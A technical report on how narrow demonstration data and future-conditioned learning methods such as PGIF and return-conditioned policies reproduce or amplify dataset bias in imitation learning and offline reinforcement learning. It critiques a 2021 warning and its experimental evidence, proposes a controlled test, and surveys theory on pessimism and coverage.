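# Narrow Demonstration Data and Learning from Future Information: How Dataset Bias Is Reproduced and Amplified

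## Demonstrations, action diversity and learning from the future

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from recordings of a demonstrator that already has it, such as a person steering a car or an older program controlling a robot. Engineers use such recordings where trial and error would be slow or dangerous. The system also learns the demonstrator's habits. Experts tend to do the same thing each time they meet the same situation, so their recordings contain little evidence about other actions.

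A recording is complete before training starts, so some methods also give the learner facts about what happened later in it, such as the final score or the place the demonstrator reached. *Policy Gradients Incorporating the Future* (Venuto, Lau and colleagues, 2021) proposed one such method and warned that it might make it easier for the learner to absorb the biases of a narrow dataset.

### A driver at a junction

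A driver crosses the same junction every working day in a car with a camera and a data logger. The *state* is the car's position and speed, the signs, and the other vehicles in view, as logged at one instant. The *action* is what the driver does next, which here is either going or waiting. A *reward* is a number that scores a step. In this example, the car earns 1 for clearing the junction within ten seconds without forcing anyone else to brake, and 0 otherwise. The sequence of states, actions and rewards on one crossing is a *trajectory*, and the sum of its rewards is the *return*. Researchers often add up only the rewards still to come from a given step, a sum that *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) calls the return-to-go.

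A *policy* is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state, written π(a|s). The policy that produced a dataset, here the driver's, is its *behaviour policy*, β(a|s). The learner usually knows it only through the choices in the log. If the log holds 100 crossings from the same state, and the driver went on 80 of them and waited on 20, the natural estimate of β(go|s) is 0.8.

### Copying the driver and improving on the driver

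Behavioural cloning treats the driver's recorded action in each state as the correct answer. Training adjusts the policy to minimise the average of −log π(a|s) over all recorded pairs, which raises the probability of whatever the driver did. Where the states are few enough to count, the resulting policy gives each action a probability of T(s,a)/T(s), the number of times the action appears in the state divided by the number of visits to the state (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025, *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*). A clone of the driver above therefore goes 80% of the time. Cloning doesn't use rewards, but it is the usual first stage of training for robot controllers and for language models, whose "actions" are the next pieces of text. Its best-known weakness is drift. A small error takes the system into a state that the demonstrator never visited, where it has nothing to copy and the next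 error is likely to be larger.

Offline reinforcement learning also starts from a fixed log, with no new driving, but it uses the rewards. It seeks the policy with the highest expected return, even if the driver never followed that policy. Many algorithms estimate a value Q(s,a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following some policy from there on, and then favour actions with high values. This allows what Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, call stitching, in which the algorithm combines a recorded trip from A to B with another from B to C to form a trip from A to C that nobody made. However, a neural network also outputs values for actions missing from the log, and if such a value is too high, no recorded outcome corrects it. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, sort the existing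 remedies into methods that hold the learned policy close to β and methods that deliberately underestimate returns, both of which keep the learner near what the demonstrator did.

### Varied actions and varied states

*Action diversity* measures how much the recorded actions vary within the same state. A common measure is the conditional entropy H(A|S), which averages −Σ β(a|s) log₂ β(a|s) over the states in the data. With two possible actions, it ranges from 0 bits, when the driver always takes the same action in a given state, to 1 bit for an even split. The 80/20 driver scores about 0.72 bits.

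*State coverage* is the range of situations the data contain, which is distinct from action diversity. A taxi driver who crosses every junction in a city, in all weathers, but always responds the same way to a given situation produces data with wide state coverage and no action diversity. A beginner who tries every pedal in one corner of an empty car park produces varied actions in very few states. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023) observe in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* that earlier work on collecting demonstrations mostly tried to widen the range of states and overlooked how the expert acts in each one.

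Experts score low on action diversity because they take the same action nearly every time when one is clearly best. In the extreme case of a deterministic demonstrator, *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) points out that the log pairs each state with exactly one action. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports measurements from 150 datasets, generated in six simulated environments with five kinds of demonstrator. On average, the expert data had the highest returns but low counts of distinct state–action pairs, while random and mixed data showed the opposite pattern. The count is only indirect evidence of action diversity, since a demonstrator can also score low by visiting few states. But the expert in this study was a program that always took its top-rated action, so it repeated the same action whenever it returned to a state.

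Human experts are less consistent. They pause, make small errors, and may have several good ways of doing the same task. This variation doesn't necessarily help the learner. Belkhale and colleagues found that in several human datasets, less consistent actions within a state often went with lower success for the cloned policy. Consistency makes an expert easy to copy, but it becomes a problem when a learner has to compare actions, because the learner needs examples of each action. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) therefore describes the data requirement of offline reinforcement learning in terms of state-action pairs. The log must contain the relevant actions in the relevant states often enough to rank them.

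A related term, *action coverage*, refers to whether an action that matters receives enough probability, however varied the other actions are. Wagenmaker and colleagues define it exactly: a learned policy covers the demonstrator with parameter γ if π(a|s) ≥ γβ(a|s) for every state and action. With γ = 0.5, a policy trained on the driver's log would have to wait at least 10% of the time, half the driver's rate. But a small log may contain no waiting by chance. If it held only five crossings from that state, the probability of this would be about one in three (0.8⁵), and the clone would then never wait.

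### The D4RL datasets

Many experiments on these questions use D4RL, the public benchmark that Fu and colleagues released in 2020. Each task pairs a fixed dataset with a simulator in which researchers test the trained policy. They report results on a scale where 0 is the average return of random actions and 100 is the average return of an expert or, for some tasks, an estimate of the best possible score. Researchers still use the benchmark. For example, *DT-JEPA* (October 2026) tests on its medium, medium-expert and AntMaze data.

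| Dataset type | Source of the actions | Approximate size | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | A program whose training stopped early, at about a third of the expert's score | 1 million steps | Simulated robots that run or hop |
| Expert | A program trained to completion | 1 million steps | The same robots |
| Medium-expert | Medium and expert data in equal parts | 2 million steps | The same robots |
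| Human | A person, with 25 demonstrations per task | 5,000 to 11,000 steps | A simulated robot hand that twirls a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail |
| AntMaze | A walking controller that follows waypoints from a route planner | 1 million steps | A four-legged robot that earns a reward only at the goal of a maze |

The sizes come from Fu and colleagues, from *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) for the expert data, and from *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World* (2026) for the human demonstrations. The robot-hand tasks also have an expert version, which comes from a policy refined with reinforcement learning. Fu and colleagues took both that version and the human demonstrations from a 2018 paper by Rajeswaran and colleagues.

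In AntMaze, "medium" refers to the size of the maze, not the skill of the demonstrator. The suffix "diverse" means that the robot walked from random starting points to random goals, and "play" means that it walked between hand-picked places. The controller's next move depends on the waypoint it is following, so the robot can take quite different actions from the same position in the maze.

The word "expert" in medium-expert does not show how narrow those data are. When two datasets are pooled in equal parts, H(A|S) is at least the average of their separate values, and it is higher than that average if the two policies act differently in the same states. The mixture can still be narrower than the medium data alone if the expert half is narrow enough. Human data are thin because 25 demonstrations, even from a person whose actions vary, leave most states with one example or none.

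### Four ways to supply the future

A *future-conditioned learner* is a policy or value function that receives information from later in the same trajectory during training. That information does not exist yet when the system acts, and methods differ in what they use instead.

The simplest uses a **target return**. Chen and colleagues train a network to predict the recorded action from the recent states and actions and the return-to-go that followed. For the driver's log, the network learns what the driver did on crossings that earned 1 and on crossings that earned 0. At test time the user supplies a desired return, and the program subtracts each reward from it as the reward arrives. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) notes that users generally set this number above the highest return theoretically possible, to draw out the best behaviour. The trained network is a *return-conditioned policy*.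 In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022), Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show that such a policy amounts to the behaviour policy with each action re-weighted by how often the requested return followed it.

**Goal relabelling** gives the learner a state to reach instead of a score. Suppose the driver meant to continue straight ahead but ended up in a side street. The trip still shows how to reach the side street, so it can be used as a successful demonstration of that goal. The best-known version is Hindsight Experience Replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017. In training, the learner receives a state that the trajectory later reached and treats it as the original goal. This can be the last state or, as *GCHR* (2025) describes, a random later one. At test time, the user's real goal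 replaces it. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) explains that relabelling is legitimate because the demonstrator's intended goal does not change the effect of an action.

An **inferred latent** carries a richer summary of the future. In the method of Venuto and colleagues, a second network reads the recorded trajectory backwards, from its end to the present step, and compresses it into a vector of numbers, z. The policy becomes π(a|s,z), and the value function receives a similar vector of its own. At test time there is no trajectory to read, so the program draws z from a *prior*, a distribution that depends only on the current state. To keep training similar to testing, the method adds a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, that grows as the summary of the real future departs from what the prior would produce. A heavy penalty leaves little information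 about the future in z, while with a light one the policy can come to depend on details that the prior cannot supply.

In the last approach, a **hindsight teacher** that receives future information trains a student that does not. *HINT-WAM* (Phuong, Li and Wang, 2026) applies this idea to world action models, which are robot controllers that jointly choose movements and predict video. The teacher is a copy of the controller with an added module that reads later frames of the demonstration. The student receives only the current camera image, the instruction and the robot's joint readings, and learns to match the teacher's actions. At test time the student runs alone and needs no substitute for the future frames, because it was trained without them as input.

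If the driver passes an obstacle on the left in half the recordings and on the right in the other half, the teacher can use the later frames to predict the side each time, but the student doesn't have those frames. A student that learned the average of the teacher's steering would drive into the obstacle. Phuong and colleagues therefore train the student to match the full distribution of the teacher's actions instead of their mean.

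In all four cases, the future includes both the consequences of the action and chance events, such as whether a cyclist appeared a moment later. *Leakage of outside events* occurs when the learner relies on information about these events, which it will not have when it acts.

### Reproduction and amplification of bias

The driver went on 80 of 100 crossings and waited on 20. If both choices succeed equally often, say three times in four, the log contains 60 successes after going and 15 after waiting. A return-conditioned policy given success as its target then goes with probability 60/75, or 80%, the same as a behavior-cloned policy. This is *reproduction of bias*, in which the over-represented action keeps roughly the share it had in the data. Conditioning on the outcome changes nothing here because both actions succeed at the same rate.

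If going still succeeds 60 times in 80 but waiting succeeds only 6 times in 20, then 60 of the 66 successful crossings involved going, and the policy's share of going rises from 80% to about 91%. We can't tell from the log alone whether this is a bias.

Going may be the better choice at this junction, since waiting tends to leave the car still stuck after ten seconds. If so, the shift is desirable in a system that learns from outcomes. A policy that favours a common action because it works better has learned a fact about the junction, even though its behaviour has become narrower.

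The same counts can arise even when the choice between going and waiting has no effect on success. Suppose the driver can see far up the cross street and the camera cannot. On 60 of the 100 days the street is quiet, and a crossing succeeds 90% of the time whether the driver goes or waits. On the other 40 days it is busy, and either choice succeeds 30% of the time. The driver always goes when the street is quiet, and on busy days goes half the time and waits half the time. Going then succeeds on 54 quiet days and 6 busy ones, while waiting succeeds on 6 busy days. The log and the learned policy are the same as before. The traffic is a *hidden confounder*, something the demonstrator knew and the learner does not, which affected both the action and its outcome. The rise to 91% is *amplification of bias*, an increase in the share of the over-represented action beyond what its real effect on outcomes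 justifies.

Outcome information can also weaken the driver's habit. If going succeeded 45% of the time and waiting 90%, with no hidden cause, the log would hold 36 successes after going and 18 after waiting. Going would then fall from 80% of all actions to 67% of the successful ones. This is an improvement, but a modest one given that going succeeds half as often as waiting, and the policy would still mostly reflect the driver's old preference.

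## The 2021 warning and the experiment behind it

Venuto and colleagues were studying credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier decisions produced a later outcome, rather than demonstrations or bias. Their method, Policy Gradients Incorporating the Future (PGIF), gives the learner a summary of what happened next in each recorded trajectory, instead of having it plan with a learned model of the world, because accurate models are hard to learn. They warn about biased data near the end of the paper, when discussing risks, and the only result they offer in connection with it is a small loss on one of seven offline tasks.

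### How the method works

PGIF extends existing algorithms that use a value function to score actions and shift the policy towards those with high scores. The experiments tested it with two algorithms that learn from fresh experience, PPO and SAC (soft actor-critic), and one that learns from a fixed log, BRAC (Behavior Regularized Actor Critic). BRAC is a version of SAC with a penalty that grows as the learned policy departs from the behaviour policy.

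The network that reads each trajectory backwards is recurrent. At each step t, it computes b_t = f(s_{t+1}, b_{t+1}), so b_t summarizes the states from t+1 to the end. According to the appendix, the input includes only states, not actions or rewards.

The program then turns b_t into two latents, z_t for the policy and u_t for the value function. Each is drawn at random from a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on b_t. Each holds only five or ten numbers, depending on the experiment. The two latents have separate backward networks so that training the policy does not disturb the value function. The value function takes its latent as an extra input and becomes Q(s,a,u).

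The Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which holds the latents close to the prior for the present state, is the method's *information bottleneck*. Its weight, β, is unrelated to the behaviour policy β(a|s). The penalty is an upper bound on the mutual information between the latent and the rest of the trajectory, which measures how much one reveals about the other once the present state is known. Calculating this exactly is intractable because it requires the true average distribution of the latent in each state. Using the learned prior instead never lowers the result, so a small penalty guarantees that little information passes.

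The bottleneck tightens during training as its weight, β, rises from 0.0001 by 0.000001 per iteration, up to a maximum of 1. This is meant to make the finished policy depend as little as possible on information it won't have when it is used. At that rate, β would take about a million iterations to reach 1. The offline runs lasted 500,000 episodes, so if each episode counted as one iteration, β ended near 0.5.

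A network can satisfy such a penalty by ignoring the latents, so PGIF adds one of two auxiliary losses. The Force version trains another network to reconstruct b_t from the latent. The VPN version, named after value prediction networks, trains b_t to predict upcoming rewards and values, while the main objective determines how much of this information reaches the latents. In preliminary experiments, PGIF did significantly worse without either loss.

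The paper's pseudocode for the SAC version suggests one way this design could tie a learner to its data, although the authors do not discuss it. When the policy updates, it proposes an action, and the value function scores that action together with u, which summarises what followed the *recorded* action. Suppose the driver at the junction went and got across. If the policy proposes waiting, the value function scores waiting alongside a summary of a successful crossing. The more u reveals about the outcome, the less the score depends on the action, and the weaker the learned preference between going and waiting. BRAC's penalty, which favours the driver's habits, would then decide the choice. The bottleneck limits this effect, but Venuto and colleagues did not measure its size.

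The method helped on tasks with late or rare rewards. In one, an agent sees a weather forecast, decides at the first step whether to take an umbrella, and learns only at the end whether the choice was right. SAC scored 0.41 on a scale where 1 is optimal, and SAC with PGIF scored 0.60. In a U-shaped maze with a reward only at the goal, neither SAC nor PPO earned any reward, while the best PGIF version averaged 0.5 out of 1 over ten seeds.

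### The wording of the warning

In their discussion section, Venuto and colleagues write that future information "may exacerbate biases present in the experience or offline dataset". Their example is expert data, which they say is known to lack action diversity, though they cite no source. They add that further conditioning on the future "could force these biases to be incorporated more easily into the learning algorithm".

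They do not define bias or propose a way to measure it, and the two phrases describe different outcomes. "Exacerbate" suggests amplification, while "incorporated more easily" could mean only reproduction, with the learner settling on the demonstrator's habits sooner or more firmly than it otherwise would. For the driver who goes on 80 crossings in 100, the learned policy under the first reading would go more than 80% of the time, even if waiting works just as well. Under the second, it could stay at 80%.

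Their other worry concerns trajectories that earn a marginal reward. A robot might find a small prize near the entrance of a maze that holds a much larger one farther in. Because PGIF links early steps to the success that followed, the robot quickly learns the route to the small prize and may stop searching before it finds the other. This risk applies to systems that still collect their own data, since a learner confined to a fixed log does not explore. They attribute PGIF's result in the U-shaped maze to the same ability to adapt quickly once any reward arrives. They suggest withholding future information during early exploration or in unfamiliar states, but tested neither idea.

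### The offline results

The offline experiments used seven D4RL datasets. Each score is the average return, in the simulator's own units, over five training runs with different random seeds and five test episodes per run. The figure after ± is the standard error, an estimate of the uncertainty in the average.

| Dataset | BRAC | PGIF (VPN) | PGIF (Force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ant-medium | 2731 ± 329 | 3250 ± 125 | 2980 ± 164 |
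| ant-medium-expert | 2483 ± 329 | 3048 ± 362 | 2431 ± 417 |
| hopper-medium | 1757 ± 183 | 2327 ± 399 | 1930 ± 44 |
| walker2d-medium | 3687 ± 25 | 3989 ± 259 | 3821 ± 341 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 5462 ± 198 | 6037 ± 324 | 6231 ± 303 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 5580 ± 105 | 5418 ± 76 | 5491 ± 143 |
| antmaze-umaze | 0.5 ± 0.16 | 0.95 ± 0.0 | 0.7 ± 0.15 |

Halfcheetah-medium-expert was the only task on which neither variant beat BRAC. VPN fell short by 162 points (about 3%) and Force by 89 (about 2%). Combining the errors of the two averages gives a standard error of about 130 for VPN's gap and 177 for Force's. Gaps that small relative to their errors often arise by chance in five runs. On ant-medium-expert, VPN beat BRAC by 565 points, again only slightly more than one standard error, and Force was 52 points behind.

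Most of the gains are no more certain. The gain exceeds twice its standard error in only two of the table's fourteen comparisons with BRAC: Force on halfcheetah-medium and VPN on antmaze-umaze. The error of zero in the second case is puzzling, because a success rate over five episodes must be a multiple of 0.2, so five runs with identical results could not average 0.95.

The authors guess that PGIF did slightly worse on medium-expert data because a lack of action diversity "makes learning a dynamics representation difficult". The results in the table fit this guess, since both PGIF variants beat BRAC on all five of the other datasets but PGIF did worse in three of the four comparisons on medium-expert data. On this explanation, PGIF loses its advantage because narrow data leave the backward network with a poor summary of the future. The warning describes a different problem, in which PGIF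 works as designed and absorbs the demonstrator's habits too readily.

The scores fit the warning badly. Adding a million expert steps to the halfcheetah data raised BRAC's score by 118 points, from 5,462 to 5,580, and lowered both PGIF scores by more than 600. The medium program reaches about a third of the expert's score, so a policy that had learned to act like the expert would have scored far above 5,500. On this dataset, the problem looks more like failing to learn from the expert half than imitating too much.

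It is also unclear whether the medium-expert data were narrower than the medium data. Venuto and colleagues reported neither entropy nor the number of distinct state–action pairs, and pooling data from two programs that act differently in the same states can make the recorded actions more varied. The medium-expert datasets also differ from the medium ones in size, average quality and number of demonstrators, any of which could affect the result. The paper includes no runs on D4RL's expert-only or human data, where their concern about expert demonstrations would apply most directly. They also did not record how often the trained policies chose each action, and a lower score cannot show that a policy became more biased without that information.

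### An experiment that would test the claim

A direct test would vary action diversity and keep everything else as constant as possible. In a simulator, the experimenter can return a robot to the same few thousand states, try two actions in each, and measure each action's value over repeated trials. A demonstrator would then choose between the two at random in fixed proportions, 50/50 in one dataset, 80/20 in another and 95/5 in a third, which lowers H(A|S) from 1 bit to 0.72 and then 0.29. The two actions would be equally good in some states, and the rarer one would be better in others. After each choice, the same controller would take over so that the datasets cover similar states. All three datasets would have the same number of steps.

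The experimenter would train PGIF as published on each dataset, along with a control that receives futures from other, randomly chosen trajectories. The control has the same networks and penalties, but its latents carry no information about what actually followed. Repeating the comparison with several values of β would show whether a tighter bottleneck changes the result.

The main measurement would be the fraction of the rare action's share that survives training, which is the coverage parameter that Wagenmaker and colleagues define. A fall from 20% to 10% and a fall from 5% to 2.5% both give 0.5, so datasets with different starting shares can be compared fairly. If the warning is right, the true futures should reduce the rare action's share more than the shuffled ones do, and the difference should grow as the data become narrower. In states where the two actions are equally good, it would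 be amplification if the learner chose the rare action less often than it appears in the data. Where the rare action is better, the same measurement would show whether future information helped or hindered the learner in finding it.

Five runs per method would be too few. Given the spread between runs on halfcheetah-medium-expert, it would take about 25 runs per method to detect a true gap of 162 points four times out of five. Testing the worry about marginal rewards would require a separate online experiment, in a maze with a small prize near the start and a large one farther away. The experimenter would count how many runs reach the large prize with and without future information.

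### Later versions and related work

Venuto and colleagues presented the paper at a NeurIPS workshop in 2021, and dblp, a computer-science bibliography, lists it at the ICLR conference in 2022. Venuto's 2023 and 2024 conference papers were instead about pretraining across several environments and using vision-language models to write reward functions. Later work on similar methods addresses related questions but does not isolate action diversity. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022), which shares an author with PGIF, criticises the KL penalty for treating future actions and chance events alike, which is a concern about luck rather than narrow data.

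It is also uncertain why future information helps at all. In *Future-Informed Actor-Critic*, Mokeddem, Lambrechts and colleagues (2026) give it only to the value function and train on experience the agent collects itself. They prove that this leaves the exact policy gradient unchanged, because the future-informed values average out to the ordinary Q(s,a). The proof does not extend to PGIF, whose policy also receives a latent. On FrozenLake, a grid world, their method learned more slowly than standard algorithms and ended with a lower return, so a loss like the one on halfcheetah-medium-expert can occur without expert demonstrations. With noise added to the FrozenLake rewards, the method beat those algorithms, but it showed no benefit on a pole-balancing task with frequent rewards. They write that the reason for the gains remains unclear.

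*Future-conditioned Unsupervised Pretraining for Decision Transformer* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to the missing test. It cites PGIF and uses a similar design, in which the policy receives a latent summary of the next part of the trajectory and a KL penalty with an adjustable weight limits what that summary can hold. Xie, Lin and colleagues first trained the policy on recordings without rewards, then let it practise in the simulator for 200,000 steps. A heavier penalty usually gave better final scores with medium data. A lighter one did better with medium-replay data, which are more varied because they contain everything a program recorded while it was still learning. This roughly fits the warning, since future information seems to have been less useful, or more harmful, on the narrower data.

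The settings Xie and colleagues chose for their main runs weaken this reading. In the first stage, when the policy learned from the recordings, the penalty was lighter on medium data than on medium-replay data for three of the four simulated robots, and the same on both for the fourth. The expected order appears only in the practice-stage settings, and only for two robots. The study also had three seeds per condition and no expert data, and its scores combine what the policy learned from the recordings with what it learned during practice.

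## Theory of learning from narrow demonstrations

Narrow data can distort a policy even when the learner receives no information about the future. A fair test of the 2021 warning must therefore include a baseline that shows how ordinary cloning and offline reinforcement learning handle actions the demonstrator rarely took.

### Rare actions in a cloned policy

Suppose an expert takes a certain action 5% of the time in a given state, and the log contains 20 visits to that state. The chance that the action never appears is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The count estimate T(s,a)/T(s) is then 0/20, and the clone never takes the action. In about 38% of such logs the action appears exactly once, and the clone takes it at the correct rate of 5%. In the remaining 26% it appears more than once, and the clone takes it too often.

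These errors cancel out across all the logs the expert might have produced. The clone's average share for the rare action is exactly 5%, so cloning does not systematically favour the common action. But an engineer trains on one log, and a rare action can easily be missing from it. The chance that it is missing falls below 5% only after 59 visits to the state. In a task with 50 such states and 20 visits to each, the clone would lack the rare action in about 18 of them.

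Despite these gaps, cloning does well at matching the demonstrator's expected return. Wagenmaker and colleagues cite a 2020 theorem by Rajaraman and colleagues that limits how far the clone falls short. With S states and N demonstrations of L steps each, the average shortfall is at most on the order of L²S log N / N. Without reward information, no other method can guarantee a much better result across all tasks.

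The theorem compares the clone with the demonstrator, and a rare action contributes little to the demonstrator's average. If the common action is worth 0.9 and the rare one 1.0, an expert who takes the rare action 5% of the time averages 0.905. A clone that never takes it averages 0.9, only 0.005 less. But if the goal is to improve on the expert by always taking the better action, which would average 1.0, the clone falls short by 0.1, twenty times as much.

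The counts describe a learner that treats every state separately. A neural network shares information between similar states and rarely gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so it may recover an action missing from one state's demonstrations by learning from neighbouring states. It can't do so if the expert neglected the action in all of those states too.

### Practice with a cloned policy

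Engineers often clone a demonstrator first and then adjust the policy by trial and error, according to the rewards it earns. This second stage can only reinforce actions that the policy tries, so Wagenmaker and colleagues define demonstrator action coverage, the requirement introduced earlier that π(a|s) ≥ γβ(a|s) for every state and action at each step of the task, with γ above zero. A clone that has lost even one of the demonstrator's actions fails for every positive γ. A policy that passes may need up to 1/γ times as many attempts as the demonstrator to try a given action, or up to 100 times as many when γ = 0.01.

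Their Proposition 2 shows that cloning can fail this test in a way that practice can't repair. The proof uses a machine with three levers. For some small ε, the demonstrator pulls the first lever with probability 1 − 4ε and each of the others with probability 2ε. The first lever always gives a reward of 0. In one version of the machine, the second lever gives a reward of 1 and the third gives 0, and in the other, these rewards are reversed. The demonstrator's average reward is 2ε in either version.

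If the log contains only pulls of the first lever, the clone pulls nothing else and earns 0, and no policy restricted to the clone's actions comes within ε of the demonstrator's return. By the proposition, this happens with probability at least one half when there are fewer than 1/(20ε) demonstrations. With ε = 0.01, the threshold is five demonstrations. This is conservative, because the chance that a log of N demonstrations contains only the first lever is (1 − 4ε)ᴺ, which is about 82% after five demonstrations and falls to one half only after about 17.

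The clone then practises and earns 0 on every pull in both versions of the machine. Because the records from the two versions are identical, no algorithm can use them to work out whether the second or the third lever gives a reward. However long the clone practises, and whatever rule the algorithm uses to choose its final policy, the expected reward falls at least 0.5 short of the maximum in one of the two versions.

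The proposition proves that such cases exist but doesn't show how common they are. Its demonstrator also performs poorly, spending 96% of its pulls on a worthless lever when ε = 0.01. Losing a rare alternative does less damage when an expert's usual action is good. The result still shows that a high-scoring clone can be a bad starting point for improvement.

The second part of the proposition assumes that the learner practises only with the clone's own actions, so occasional random actions would avoid the trap. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that random actions substantially reduce performance in some tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps with two possible actions at each, and one wrong action forfeits the reward. A policy that acts at random 1% of the time picks the wrong action on 0.5% of steps and completes the task only about 61% of the time. An action missing from the clone still gets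 a probability of only 0.5%, so if the demonstrator took that action half the time, γ is only 0.01. This report discusses remedies that add variety more selectively, such as posterior behavioural cloning or noisier demonstrations, with the later trials.

### Value errors on rarely tried actions

Offline reinforcement learning can rank actions by their outcomes, so a narrow log affects it differently. Suppose the driver from the earlier example went at 98 of 100 crossings and succeeded 88 times, and waited at the other two and succeeded both times. The estimated success rates are about 90% for going and 100% for waiting, so a learner that picks the action with the highest estimate would always wait. Even if waiting works only half the time, two waits will both succeed a quarter of the time.

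This error leads the learner away from the demonstrator's usual action. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) uses the same kind of example to explain why abundant data on a good action do not protect a learner from overestimating a bad one by chance. The more actions the learner compares, the more likely it is to pick one whose value it has overestimated.

In a task with many steps, the error spreads. Many algorithms train Q(s,a) towards the reward just received plus the highest estimated value in the next state, a procedure called *bootstrapping*. Suppose the driver always went at the next junction too, and waiting there is really worth 0.2 but the network outputs 0.95. The algorithm uses 0.95 as the highest value and raises its estimate for the action that led there. Further updates spread the overestimate back along the route, one step at a time.

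Varied data may not solve this problem. Che describes a theorem by Wang and colleagues showing that, for some tasks, every algorithm needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of steps, even if the dataset varies in every feature the learner uses to represent states and actions. Such a dataset may still lack the sequence of actions that leads to the reward.

### Pessimism

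The usual remedy is *pessimism*, which lowers an action's estimated value according to how uncertain the estimate is. In the simplest version, which Che describes, the learner ranks actions by q̂(s,a) − λU(s,a), where q̂ is the estimated value, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and U is roughly 1/√n for an action recorded n times in that state. With λ = 1, the value of going at the junction drops from 0.90 to 0.80, and the value of waiting, which was recorded twice, drops from 1.00 to 0.29, so the learner goes.

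When algorithms use neural networks, exactly the same state rarely occurs twice, so practical algorithms need substitutes for the count. Some train two value networks and use the lower output. As Che notes, this equals the average of the two outputs minus half the difference between them, so disagreement between the networks acts as the penalty. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) instead adds a term to the training objective that lowers the values. *Behaviour regularisation*, which BRAC uses in the experiments by Venuto and colleagues, keeps the policy close to the demonstrator's.

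Jiang and Xie give a short argument for why pessimism works. Let R(a) be the true value of an action and L(a) a lower bound that holds with high probability. The learner picks the action â with the highest lower bound. Its true value is at least L(â), which is at least L(a) for any other action a. So the loss from choosing â instead of a is at most R(a) − L(a), the amount by which the learner underestimated a. This limit doesn't depend on errors about any other action, whereas a learner that uses plain estimates can be misled by one bad estimate of any action.

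This caution is useful when mistakes are dangerous. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that avoids risky manoeuvres that have too few trials in the training data. But the penalty depends on how often the demonstrator took an action, not on whether the action is bad. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pessimistic policy also avoids poorly recorded regions where the true value might be high.

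Under the simple penalty with λ = 1, if the driver went on 80 crossings and waited on 20, the learner chooses waiting only when its estimated success rate is 11 percentage points higher than that of going. With a split of 95 to 5, the required difference is 34 points. A hundred times as much data at the same split reduces it to about 3 points. A narrow log can therefore support a fair comparison if it is large enough, but a small one considerably favors the action the demonstrator usually took.

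*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) applies this reasoning to industrial scheduling, where the learner decides the order in which machines process jobs. With a narrow dataset, the learner gives useful actions low values because it can't distinguish a bad action from one that nobody tried. The paper suggests that random schedules were better training data because they supply more of the missing comparisons. Their advantage shrank or reversed in tests that removed complete trajectories or a reward matching the real objective, so varied actions were not sufficient without usable information about their results.

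### The single-policy guarantee

For a task with many steps, theorists measure how well the data cover a policy with a number C. For each combination of state and action, they divide how often the policy would produce it by how often it appears in the data, and C is the largest of these ratios. At a single junction where the driver went 80% of the time, a policy that always goes has C = 1/0.8 = 1.25, and one that always waits has C = 1/0.2 = 5. For the policy that always waits, C rises to 20 if the driver waited only 5% of the time, and is infinite if the driver never waited.

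Algorithms without pessimism generally need a small C for every policy they might consider. This condition, *all-policy coverage*, is hard to meet. Che points out that in the board game Go, some policy can reach almost any combination of position and move. *Single-policy coverage* requires a finite C for only one policy worth matching. Jiang and Xie prove that with enough pessimism, the learned policy's shortfall relative to any covered policy is at most proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of recorded steps. If C rises from 5 to 20, the same guarantee requires four times as much data. The theorem assumes that the learner's value functions are flexible enough for the task, and the algorithm for its most general version is too slow to run.

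The covered policy can differ from the demonstrator's. It can be stitched together from several trajectories, provided that the data contain every action it takes in the states it reaches. The theorem gives no guarantee for actions outside the log. Che applies this to driving data, which usually come from people and cover only what those people did, and concludes that the realistic objective is to match the demonstrated behaviour, since no algorithm can guarantee to beat it.

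### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

If pessimism keeps a learner close to the data, and the data contain only one course of action, the reward should hardly matter. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* by training about 16,000 policies, many of them on deliberately wrong rewards. These were zero everywhere, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true reward with its sign reversed, which gave good behaviour the lowest return. The tests covered 15 datasets from the D4RL benchmark and 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark.

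The table gives some of their results for ATAC, a pessimistic algorithm, on the D4RL scale. The scores are averages over ten training runs, with standard errors below 4 points. The simulator scored every policy with the true reward, regardless of which reward the policy was trained on.

| Dataset | Cloning | ATAC, true reward | ATAC, zero reward | ATAC, random reward | ATAC, reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
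| walker2d-expert | 108.3 | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
| halfcheetah-expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| hopper-medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the expert datasets, reversing the reward lowered scores by one or two points. Li and colleagues attribute this to what they call a survival instinct, a figurative name for pessimism's long-term effect. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm behaves as if it were maximising the reward it receives under the constraint that it never leaves the states and actions in the data. When an optimal expert always takes the same action in a state, only one policy satisfies the constraint, so the reward does not affect the solution.

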